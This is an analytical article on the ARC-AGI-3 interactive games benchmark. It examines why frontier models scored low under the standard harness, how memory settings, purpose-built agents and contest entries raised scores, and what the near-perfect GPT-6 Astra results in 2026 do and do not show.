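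Kamradt told Push to Talk that scores were low partly because companies had trained their models very heavily for programming, and the models did much worse on anything unfamiliar. The other reason he gave was that ARC Prize had decided to give the models no special help. Lukas Donkers, the first developer the foundation hired for the project, expected that only a completely new kind of AI system would master the benchmark. Within six months, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games using the provider adapter.

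The decision to give models no help was the most disputed part of the test. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of whoever wrote the harness. Kamradt says the foundation draws the line at the company's API, its public interface for developers. The foundation counts anything behind the API as part of the model, because the company sells the same service for many other purposes, but excludes instructions or tools that someone adds in front of it.

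This line is easy to apply, but it treats similar things differently. A forum user asked why a model may use a Python interpreter that the company runs behind the API but not one that the tester supplies. Chollet argues that an AI with general intelligence could make its own harness if it needed one. But a model needs somewhere to run code before it can build a tool, and the official test does not provide that.

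### Whether the models could see the games

Human testers see a picture, while models receive 4,096 colour codes. A Hacker News critic called eyesight a harness that only the humans were allowed to use. Chollet jokingly offered to restrict the test to robots that come to the test centre and use the keyboard and mouse.

ARC Prize's stronger evidence comes from an experiment with a variant of the game tr87, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. The foundation concludes that neither perception nor the text format was holding the model back. But the harness let Opus run Python code on the record of its play, and a short program can pick out shapes and movements that are hard to find in thousands of numbers. The harness may therefore have helped the model perceive the game as well as plan.

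*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that perception was the main problem. In its tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of the game ls20 with the grid presented in several formats. Given the grid as text, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. Given a picture of the same grid, it needed 12 to 24 actions. When it also had a description of the scene and could write programs, it finished in 6, compared with about 10 for a person.

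The difference is large, but Banwait ran each version only once, on one easy level. In a second test, on a harder level, Gemini failed with screenshots alone and won in six actions after reading a briefing. Banwait takes this as more evidence that the model could plan well once it perceived the scene correctly. This test is less convincing because the briefing also explained what the objects did and how the mechanics worked, which players of ARC-AGI-3 are supposed to discover for themselves. The result shows that Gemini could carry out a plan once it knew the rules.

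The text format probably made the games harder for the early models, but it did not make them impossible. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, without special tools for reading the grid.

Limited memory also handicapped the models. OpenAI said in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 grids at one character per cell.

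### What went wrong in 160 replays

ARC Prize can replay a game next to the model's written reasoning, so people can see where an attempt went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examined 160 replays of two newer models playing the public games. On the semi-private set, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%.

The researchers wrote down a correct strategy for each game, then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with that strategy. They looked for patterns across games and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure but did not publish how often each occurred.

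In the most common kind of failure, the model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored 0% on the game.

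This failure is evidence that poor perception alone does not explain the models' failures. Opus read the grid well enough to identify the effects of both actions it needed within six moves, but it did not combine them. It may still have misread the target pattern.

In the second kind of failure, the model mistook the game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and so did not look for the right combination of rotation and colour. It scored 0%. In other games, the models thought they were playing *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Sokoban* or *Pong*. The games contained no words or cultural symbols, but the models still saw resemblances to famous games and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. Gemini made a similar mistake when it searched for the TEA in *Pokémon Blue*.

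People also draw analogies with other games, and an analogy can be a sensible first guess. But the models had trouble abandoning that guess when the evidence went against it. ARC Prize attributes this to the influence of their training data, an explanation that fits the examples. The replays alone cannot show how much of the problem came from that influence and how much from a general weakness in revising beliefs.

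The third kind of failure was carrying a mistaken theory from a completed level into the next. In ka59, the player controls two characters and has to get them to two targets. Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was forgiving enough for it to win anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects, but Opus still tried to fill each target by clicking on it and got no further.

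Opus scored 2.04% on ka59. The first of seven levels is worth at most about 4% of the game, so this score implies a human baseline of roughly 28 actions. Opus was therefore fairly efficient on a level it had misunderstood. It earned credit for that efficiency under RHAE, but only a little, because the first level has a low weight.

The two models also differed in how they handled theories about a game, which their scores do not show. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on one theory and act on it with confidence, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but it seldom turned it into a plan. In ar25, the player has to move pieces and mirrors so that the reflections match a target. Opus recognised the mirrored movement by its fourth step and finished the first level. GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirror effect, but kept suggesting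 that the game might be *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* or the Tower of Hanoi.

Opus recognised the mirror early but still played inefficiently. Its score of 0.15% for ar25 implies that it took more than four times the human number of actions on the first level. On the second level, it eventually discovered that it could move the mirror, but then began to follow rules it had made up, such as that it had to punch holes in the shapes.

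The evidence about GPT-5.5's thinking is weaker than the evidence about Opus. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that asked it to explain more. The run that produced its official score may have gone differently. GPT-5.5 also kept reopening old questions, but the harness may have caused some of this, since a model that loses its private reasoning after every action would be expected to do the same. Lost reasoning is a less likely explanation for Opus's failure in ka59, where it carried the same wrong theory about clicking from one level to the next.

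## Agents built specially for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tested frontier models with as little help as possible. Other researchers built agents specially for its games, and some of these scored far higher with the same models. Their results show how much of the difficulty human engineering could remove. It is less clear how well that engineering works on games its builders did not have in mind.

### Searching for actions that change the screen

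The first such agents date from the summer of 2025, when ARC Prize ran a month-long contest with three public games and three hidden ones. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, teams competed to finish the most levels of the hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, finished 18 levels and scored 12.58%. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, a small research lab in Zurich, built it.

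StochasticGoose was a small neural network rather than a language model. During play, it learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and it tried those actions more often than the rest. In vc33, a game played by clicking, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which parts of the screen responded. The method does not represent a goal, so it finishes a level when enough actions that change the screen happen to add up to a win.

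This took 255,964 actions, or about 14,200 for each level it finished. By comparison, ARC Prize's charts of people playing the public preview games stop at 600 actions per game, though some people needed more. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, also relied on search. It built a map of the screens it had reached and dropped actions that changed nothing or led in circles. Fluxonian, which used a language model, scored higher than Blind Squirrel (8.04% against 6.71%) because it used far fewer actions, but it ranked lower because it finished only five levels.

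RHAE, the score for the full benchmark, penalizes this kind of search much more than the 2025 score did, because it squares the ratio that the earlier score used unsquared. The cutoff in ARC Prize's own tests of models is even stricter. It would stop an agent before its 25th click on the first level of vc33, which takes people fewer than five actions, and StochasticGoose would have needed hundreds more clicks to learn what it could click on.

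On MLST, a podcast that Tufa Labs sponsors, Smit described how the method collapsed under the new scoring and on unseen games.

### The Duke harness and its two games

Before the launch, ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses for frontier models. The researchers could see only three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The Duke University team's harness let the model use Python to pull details from the record of its play, instead of filling its context window with old grids. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people took.

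ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the full public set. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the tr87 variant from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that a harness's performance on games its builders had seen "does not translate to unseen environments", let alone to other kinds of task.

Two games are too few to support that conclusion, and the result on one of them is evidence against it. The Duke team had seen neither tr87 nor bp35, so the 97.1% was a success on an unseen game. The two results do show that the harness helps on some games but not all. But even if the two games had been picked at random, one success in two would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and ARC Prize seems to have picked them as extremes. bp35 is also unusually hard, even for people.

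The same team later ran a newer harness on all 25 public games in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4%, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 97.4% when they counted the better of up to two runs per game. Perfect scores on the other 24 games would give an average of only 96%, so Fable 5 must have scored at least 35% on bp35, which cost $298 to run. A harness of this kind could therefore handle bp35 with a stronger model. By then, however, the team could look at all 25 games, so these scores do not show whether a harness works on games its builders have not seen.

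A better reason ARC Prize has for keeping such harnesses off its official leaderboard is that they contain human preparation. It distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means using knowledge of particular public games. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by giving the model strategies for them or training it on imitations. Testing on hidden games rules out most task-specific overfitting but doesn't rule out any domain-specific overfitting.

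### Writing the game as a program

A coding agent is a language model that can write files and run programs. It can learn a game by writing a program that simulates it, checking the program against what has happened in the game so far, and then using the program to search for a way to win. Moves in the simulation do not count towards the score, so the agent can try a million of them.

Let *s*ₜ be the state of the game before move *t*, and *a*ₜ the action taken. The agent tries to write a function *f* for which

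*f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *s*ₜ₊₁

holds for every move it has made. To test *f*, it replays its old actions through the program and compares the predicted boards with the recorded ones. A mismatch means that a rule is wrong or missing. Once everything matches, the agent searches for a series of actions that leads from the current state to one it believes is a win. It plays those actions, and if the game departs from the prediction, it goes back to correct the program.

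The game m0r0, in which the player moves two blocks through a maze, shows why this helps. If each block could stand on 100 tiles, there would be 10,000 combinations of positions, too many to follow in written reasoning. A program can check them all in a moment. In Fox and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 wrote such a program without being told to, extended it when later levels introduced switches, and found routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs.

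Some harnesses require the model to work this way. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues compare their harness, Schema, to a physicist who proposes a law and tests it. The 99% score combines two models' results in a way that favours high scores. Opus 4.8 played every game first, Fable 5 replayed those on which Opus scored below 80%, and the better result counted.

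A program that matches every past move can still be wrong about a part of the game the agent has not reached. It also does not supply the goal, which the agent has to guess from the screen. The method suits ARC-AGI-3 particularly well because the games have small boards and fixed rules with no randomness. An exact simulation of an office, or even of *Pokémon*, would be much harder for an agent to write, so success with this method is limited evidence of competence in less orderly settings.

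### Does the agent need the program?

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of one agent on the 25 public games to test which parts of the method matter. The simplest version had to keep a description of the game in words. The second also had to maintain a program of the game, and the third was also prompted regularly to simplify that program. The fourth also had tools for checking the program against the recorded boards. All four could run Python at any time.

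The version with the checking tools scored highest with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sometimes by a narrow margin, but used much more resources. Requiring a program without those tools did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 the agent did better when it had to write only a description in words. A stronger model or longer reasoning often made more difference than changing the version. Rodionov ran each combination only once per game, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

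With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, even the agent that kept its description in words finished every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong enough model evidently needs no instruction on when to write a program. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, and Rodionov did not test it on the private ones. His earlier paper, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), calls the private games the decisive test of whether his tools are general or have adapted to the public games.

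### PRO-LONG and a record the model can search

PRO-LONG's harness logs every action and the resulting board, together with the model's short plans, and does not require the model to write a program that simulates the game. The harness never summarises or deletes anything in the log, which grew to more than 320,000 lines in one game. The model cannot read all of that, so it searches the log with text commands or Python, for example to find each moment when the score changed.

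Fox and colleagues measured how much the log and the tools contributed by running GPT-5.5 on the public games with different combinations.

| What GPT-5.5 had | Score |
|---|---|
| All the usual coding tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, which it could only read | 23.1% |
| Log and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log and all the usual coding tools | 41.2% |

The log and the tools together raised the score by 17 points. The log helped little when the model could only read it, and the tools helped much less without a log. Most of the gain came in games where the current screen does not show everything the player needs to know. In g50t, for instance, the player creates ghosts that repeat earlier routes, so the solution depends on exactly where the player walked before. The log made little difference in cd82, the paint-dipping game, because most of what matters is visible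 on the screen.

PRO-LONG's instructions, which are about 30 lines long, also give the model advice about the games. They say that a higher score means a finished level and that most games limit the number of steps. They suggest sorting the connected shapes on the board into players, walls and goals, and testing a new idea with only one or two actions. ARC Prize's official prompt contains none of this. The version without a log got the same advice, so the advice does not explain the 17-point difference between the two versions. But it may partly explain why the version without a log reached 24%, when GPT-5.5 scored under 1% in the official test on harder games.

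The log seems to be useful outside ARC-AGI-3 too. Fox and colleagues also tried it in *NetHack*, an old dungeon game in which death is permanent. The agent played the same dungeon five times in a row and could search the record of its earlier attempts. On a scale where 100% corresponds to winning, GPT-5.6's best attempt averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The instructions contained advice about *NetHack*, but both versions of the agent received it. For this one component, the result is direct evidence against ARC Prize's claim that what works in an ARC-AGI-3 harness will not carry over to other domains.

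ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG and described the tools the model wrote for tu93, a maze game with guards. Astra began with maze_solver.py, a program for finding routes. It added combat_solver.py when it had to fight, and patrol_solver.py to predict how the guards moved. Another program, sync_state.py, checked predictions against the actual board.

Fox and colleagues supplied the log and a place to run code, and Astra worked out which tools the game required. As with the pathfinders that Gemini wrote for *Pokémon*, the model deserves most of the credit for the solution. ARC Prize still treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no way to run code. That is a fair objection to comparing the score with a human one, but it matters less for judging the model, since Astra did almost perfectly with the provider adapter, without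 PRO-LONG.

### Model or harness?

Several developers have reported large gains from a harness. NVIDIA (2026) says its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and argues that system design, and not only the model, can produce such results. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games in another NVIDIA harness, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test.

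That 72-point gain overstates what a specially built harness adds, because ARC Prize's setup at the time kept discarding the model's reasoning. OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model on the same games by changing only its memory settings. The choice of model also matters, since the NVIDIA harness reached only 50.2% with the older GPT-5.5, about 35 points less than with the newer model.

Harnesses have also become simpler as models have improved. An earlier NVIDIA system, DreamTeam, used six cooperating agents, 1,821 lines of instructions for their roles, and a 4,690-line program for checking predictions. The newer one uses a single agent and 50 lines of instructions about the task. Its framework, which is not specific to ARC-AGI-3, does some of the work that DreamTeam's own code did.

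ARC Prize predicts in *ARC-AGI-3* that the most general harness ideas will become part of the companies' own products, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers first used special prompts to get models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built such reasoning into its model o1. The same general harness idea can therefore count as outside help at first and as part of the model later.

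### The ARC Prize 2026 competition

The yearly ARC Prize competition takes place on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Contestants' code plays the private games without internet access, so it cannot call a commercial model and has to use one whose weights anyone can download.

Tufa Labs won a first interim prize for the best entry up to 30 June with an agent called The Duck. It ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and played by writing Python in a session that stayed open throughout the game. It could look at the board as a picture, as text, or through a tool that enlarged part of it. When the context window filled up, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

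According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance, and that it did better when it improvised. The lab attributed its gains to using images and better base models. The agents in second and third place used Google's Gemma-4-31B to look at pictures of the board and choose up to four actions at a time. The second-placed agent also had hand-written rules that favoured clicks on small, button-like shapes in rare colours. The third had many extra components for comparing possible actions, but its best run used none of them.

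Tufa Labs also won the final ARC-AGI-3 competition, with 72.56%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December, that all the winning solutions are open source and can run offline, and that the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Fox and colleagues won the separate best-paper prize with PRO-LONG.

This is the best evidence that agents built for ARC-AGI-3 can do well on games their builders have never seen. An agent tuned only to the 25 public games would be unlikely to score 72.56% on hidden games with mostly different mechanics. ARC Prize's conclusion from tr87 and bp35 was therefore too strong, at least within the benchmark. The result does not show how the winning agent would do outside ARC-AGI-3.

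*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how another agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which Kaggle shows while a contest is running. A separate private leaderboard decides the winner, so this score is not directly comparable with Tufa Labs' 72.56%. The agent had nine hours on a single graphics card to play 55 games, which is less than ten minutes of the card's time per game, so much of the work went into making a large model small and fast.

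| Ingredient | General or tuned to the test? |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters | General |
| Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents | General |
| Compressing the model by removing some of its subnetworks and storing others with only three bits per number | General technique, chosen to fit the contest's hardware |
| Files that remain when the context window is full | General |
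| Testing ideas about the rules in short batches of actions, and filing confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts | A general way of working, set up for unknown games |
| A small helper model that speeds up writing, trained on records of the agent's work | Tuned, but for speed |
| Reinforcement learning on records of the agent's work | Tuned |

The agent did not train on the test games, and unlike StochasticGoose, it had no network that learned where to explore. During a game it learned only through its context window and its files. But after six of the nine hours, one submission switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning. If the training records came from ARC-AGI-3's public games or imitations of them, this was targeted training. The 75.56% score is from Frieder's best submission, which may not be the one that used the trained weights, so it is not evidence that the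 training helped.

Frieder concludes that no single ingredient explains the score. Most of the ingredients are general technology, but people who knew the test chose and combined them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and none of this preparation. A weaker model with a great deal of human preparation can thus get a score on hidden games broadly similar to that of a much stronger model.

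## Memory settings and the rise to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% on the same hidden games with the provider adapter. The two setups differ in what the model can remember from one move to the next. OpenAI had pointed out this difference in July 2026, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark.

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had finished *Pokémon FireRed*. Its researchers examined individual attempts and saw Sol think for a long time before each action but make almost no progress.

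They traced much of the trouble to the harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol could still see its recent moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans and deductions behind them. In a long game, it eventually lost the record of its early play as well.

OpenAI instead trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. It rebuilt the ARC-AGI-3 harness to match, using its Responses API, the newer of its two interfaces for developers.

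The researchers first had Sol retain its reasoning. It spent less time on each action because it no longer had to interpret the board from scratch. It also learned more over the course of a game and stuck to coherent strategies. The researchers then used compaction instead of deleting old messages. Deletion had kept the context window nearly full for much of a game, which can make a model slightly worse.

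With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much output. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI gave the model no information about the games, so human knowledge of them cannot explain the gain. But OpenAI didn't publish a separate score for each setting, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. It also didn't publish a new score for the semi-private games, so the fair comparison for the 38.3% is the 13.3%. Comparing it with the 7.8% overstates the gain.

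Even with its memory restored, Sol scored far below what it could reach with tools and a prescribed method. Zeng and colleagues got 95.35% from it on the same public games using Schema, the harness that has a model write each game as a program, though they reran the games with low scores and kept the better result.

### Which settings are fair

François Chollet replied that harnesses are off limits if they were built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as allowing general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every API user can switch on. He added that ARC Prize and OpenAI had gone back and forth about how to test the company's models, especially about compaction.

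This is consistent with the line ARC Prize already drew at a company's API. Developers use retained reasoning for customer service and programming, and the setting contains nothing specific to puzzle games. Excluding it would mean testing the model under conditions that few paying customers use.

Every company has its own version of these settings. Chollet called this "a potential parity issue" and said he could accept it if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. Such reporting makes the comparison transparent but not equal. Outsiders can't run an OpenAI model with Google's compaction, so if one company's model scores higher with its own memory features, the advantage may come from the model or from the features.

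The worry applied to the older scores too. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the official test was less equal than it looked. The article's headline comparison is also flawed because it sets Sol's 38.3% on the public games against Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the official test.

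ARC Prize's documents conflict on whether the public or semi-private games are harder. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in its testing policy, where it expects scores on them to be lower. Sol's scores with the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, are consistent with the paper.

By September, ARC Prize had decided to report results from both harnesses, with clear labels. Its policy is to leave extra tools such as code execution off unless the published configuration includes them. The adapter therefore improves a model's memory without giving it the programming tools that made such a difference in PRO-LONG.

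### GPT-6 Astra under both conditions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize published its results for the model the same day. ARC Prize had run the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The scores are for the 55 semi-private games, and the costs are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
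|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, so the small differences in the adapter column mean little and give no reason to think that Astra plays better at high effort than at max. All 12 runs cost more than the policy's $10,000 limit.

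OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. Many reports compare this with Sol's 7.8%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) criticises that comparison because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the adapter added the other 37 points.

Constantin's own headline, by contrast, overstates the harness's role. Astra needed the adapter to get from 62.7% to 99.9%, but the previous model, Sol, reached only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI gave it the same kinds of memory features. If the harness alone had produced Astra's score, Sol should have come close to it.

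### Notes in shorthand

On the standard harness, Astra depended on the notes it chose to carry forward. ARC Prize had seen other models keep notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Astra invented a shorthand for each game.

In s5i5, a game with parts that extend, retract and rotate, one of Astra's notes begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". It records the level, the position of a rotating hub and, further on, the length of each part. The parts have no names, so Astra called them by their colour numbers. Another note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists three planned changes in order. A third matches each operation to the coordinates of the button that performs it. In wa30, Astra wrote down the turn number, its character's position and direction, and that it was carrying nothing.

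A model that reads only these lines on the next turn can continue the plan without studying the board again. Claude's Pokémon notes served the same purpose but were longer. But a note such as "retract10 to2" leaves out why the part has to retract, so if the plan fails, the model has to work out the reason again.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomed the notation as a vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he adds that no outsider knows how robust the ability is, which he considers the key question. We can't tell from the examples, because ARC Prize picked out a few good notes and did not publish how often Astra's notes were wrong or missed something important.

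### Why reasoning effort almost stopped mattering

The scores in the table span 45 points on the standard harness and about three with the adapter. Constantin points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than it did without the adapter at maximum effort.

Part of the explanation is that understanding can build up over many turns if the model keeps it. Suppose a model does *r* units of useful thinking per turn, and a share φ of what it has understood survives into the next turn. After many turns, its understanding levels off at

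*r* + φ*r* + φ²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − φ).

Say a puzzle takes 60 units of understanding to solve, and the model loses half of its understanding each turn. At low effort, it gains *r* = 5 units per turn, levels off at 10, and never solves the puzzle. At high effort, with *r* = 40, it has 40 units after one turn and 60 after two. If nothing is lost, the low-effort model also solves the puzzle, but in 12 turns instead of two. Effort then affects how quickly the model solves the puzzle rather than whether it can.

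Real play is more complicated than this sketch, because a model can recover a lost idea by looking at the board again. But the sketch matches OpenAI's observation that Sol spent much of its output rediscovering things.

The delay is hard to see in the scores because of the scoring rules. With the adapter, Astra at max effort used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, but a level earns the top score of 115% if the model uses just 7% fewer. On a level where Astra matched its average, it could have taken nearly twice as many actions without losing credit. So the lower effort settings may well have been less efficient than their scores suggest. There is a hint of this in the costs, since runs with the adapter got steadily more expensive as effort went down, probably because the model made more moves when it thought less about each one.

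The bottom row of the table is harder to explain. With the effort set to none, the adapter raised the score by more than 61 points, even though the model should produce little or no private reasoning for it to retain. Much of that gain presumably came from a fuller record of the model's moves and visible remarks, which the adapter compacts when it gets long. If so, the term "retained reasoning" is too narrow for what the adapter contributes.

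On the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize has not explained the result. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning writes out its thinking in its reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, the model may do that thinking in private, and the harness discards it. Anyone with the logs could test this guess by comparing the length and content of the replies at the two settings.

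### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that an AI might finish a game but would need far more exploration than a person. It now describes frontier models as almost binary, in that they either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

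If that is right, the squared ratio in RHAE matters less for frontier models than the long argument about it suggests, because counting finished levels would rank them in much the same way. ARC Prize instead says the result confirms the value of counting actions. It has a point, since a completion score could not have shown that Astra needed less experience with the games than people did.

How impressive this is depends on how much weight one gives to using few actions. For a person, pressing a key to see what happens is easier than working it out in advance, and the only bonus ARC Prize paid its testers was for finishing games, however many actions they took. Astra could reason at length before acting, so some of its lead may come from different habits. But under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the amount of practice on the task is what matters, and by that measure Astra did better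 than the median person who finished each level.

The 99.9% run cost far more than human play, at about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the electricity equivalent of the brain power they used would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

ARC Prize compared the two harnesses on 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra had solved with both. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and took a little over a quarter of the time. The comparison leaves out every game that Astra could solve only with the adapter, so it mostly covers easier cases.

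### Scores up to December 2026

Other models have since reached similar scores. In results ARC Prize released on 4 December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, again with the provider adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
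| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | not reported |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, so its score is best treated as about 80%. Either figure puts it first on the standard harness.

The adapter scores no longer separate the leading models, since the three in the table are within 2.5 points of one another, but the standard harness scores still do. Without their memory features, Gemini 4 Argon loses almost 48 points and GPT-6.2 Astra loses about 30. The ranking of companies can also change with the setup. The 100% score alone would put OpenAI first, but Anthropic's model leads by around ten points on equal terms.

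### Hidden ability or a missing skill

The gap may mean that the standard harness understated the models' abilities. OpenAI's experiment supports this, because Sol's score nearly tripled when the company restored the conditions it had trained the model for. The adapter doesn't include information about what a key does or what counts as winning, so Astra must have either already had any knowledge of a semi-private game it used in scoring 99.9% or gained it by playing.

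Strands Agents, an open-source project that makes software for building agents, reports a similar result for Claude Opus 5, which scored 99.95% with the project's general harness for developers. This was presumably on the public games, since outsiders can't run the others. A general harness may include more than memory, so the result is weaker evidence about memory than OpenAI's experiment. But like that experiment, it suggests that the official score was far below what the model can do.

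The adapter is also closer to the conditions under which ARC Prize tested people. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they kept their memory from one key press to the next. Under the standard harness, a model plays more like someone with severe amnesia who has to rely on a notebook.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. On this view, the low scores reveal a real weakness, since a competent agent that knows it will forget should write good notes.

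The models know they can carry context forward, because ARC Prize reworded its prompt in June to explicitly invite them to do so, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol had this invitation in July and still scored 7.8%. Its successor did much better under the same kind of interface, and Fable 5.2 does better still, so models can evidently learn to play this way. Frieder's contest agent, which scored 75.56% with a weaker model, is further evidence that models can play well using written records. But it could also run code, and people had told it what kind of information to record.

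Keeping notes is also useful outside games. An agent that works for a week will outgrow any context window, and it may have to hand its work over to another agent that has only the files. The adapter doesn't remove the need for notes, because compaction is also a form of note-taking and can lose an important fact in the same way. But it does make note-taking less frequent. In OpenAI's test, Sol could see about 40 boards before it needed a summary, while a model on the standard harness has to decide what to save after every move.

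The two readings can therefore both be true, because they concern different abilities. The adapter score better reflects whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, an ability the standard score understates. The standard score is better evidence of whether a model can keep working when it retains only its own notes, and it shows that Gemini 4 Argon in particular has a lot of room to improve at this. Gemini's standard score of 49.8% doesn't mean that it can't understand half the games.

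ARC Prize could test how much of the remaining weakness is a lack of skill and how much is a habit that a little advice would change. It could add a few general sentences to the prompt on what good notes contain, such as the reason for each plan and the ideas already ruled out. If scores jumped, the models had the skill but were not using it. It could also have one model take over halfway through a game with another's notes. If Gemini did much better with Fable's notes than with its own, its problem would be in writing notes rather than in using them.

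### What ARC Prize concludes, and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize called Astra's result a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, and said the model had cleared the bar the benchmark set. It did not call Astra an AGI, and had said at the launch in March that a perfect score would not prove a model was one.

The games have a narrow format and fixed rules, and each has a definite way to win. Few jobs are like that, since a colleague or customer may react differently from one day to the next.

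Early reports on GPT-6.2 Astra illustrate the difference. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what a user wants, and reports that most user feedback was negative. These are only impressions, but the same model inferred the unstated goal of every game on ARC-AGI-3. Finding a goal that a puzzle designer has built into a small grid seems to be a different skill from finding one that a person has described badly.

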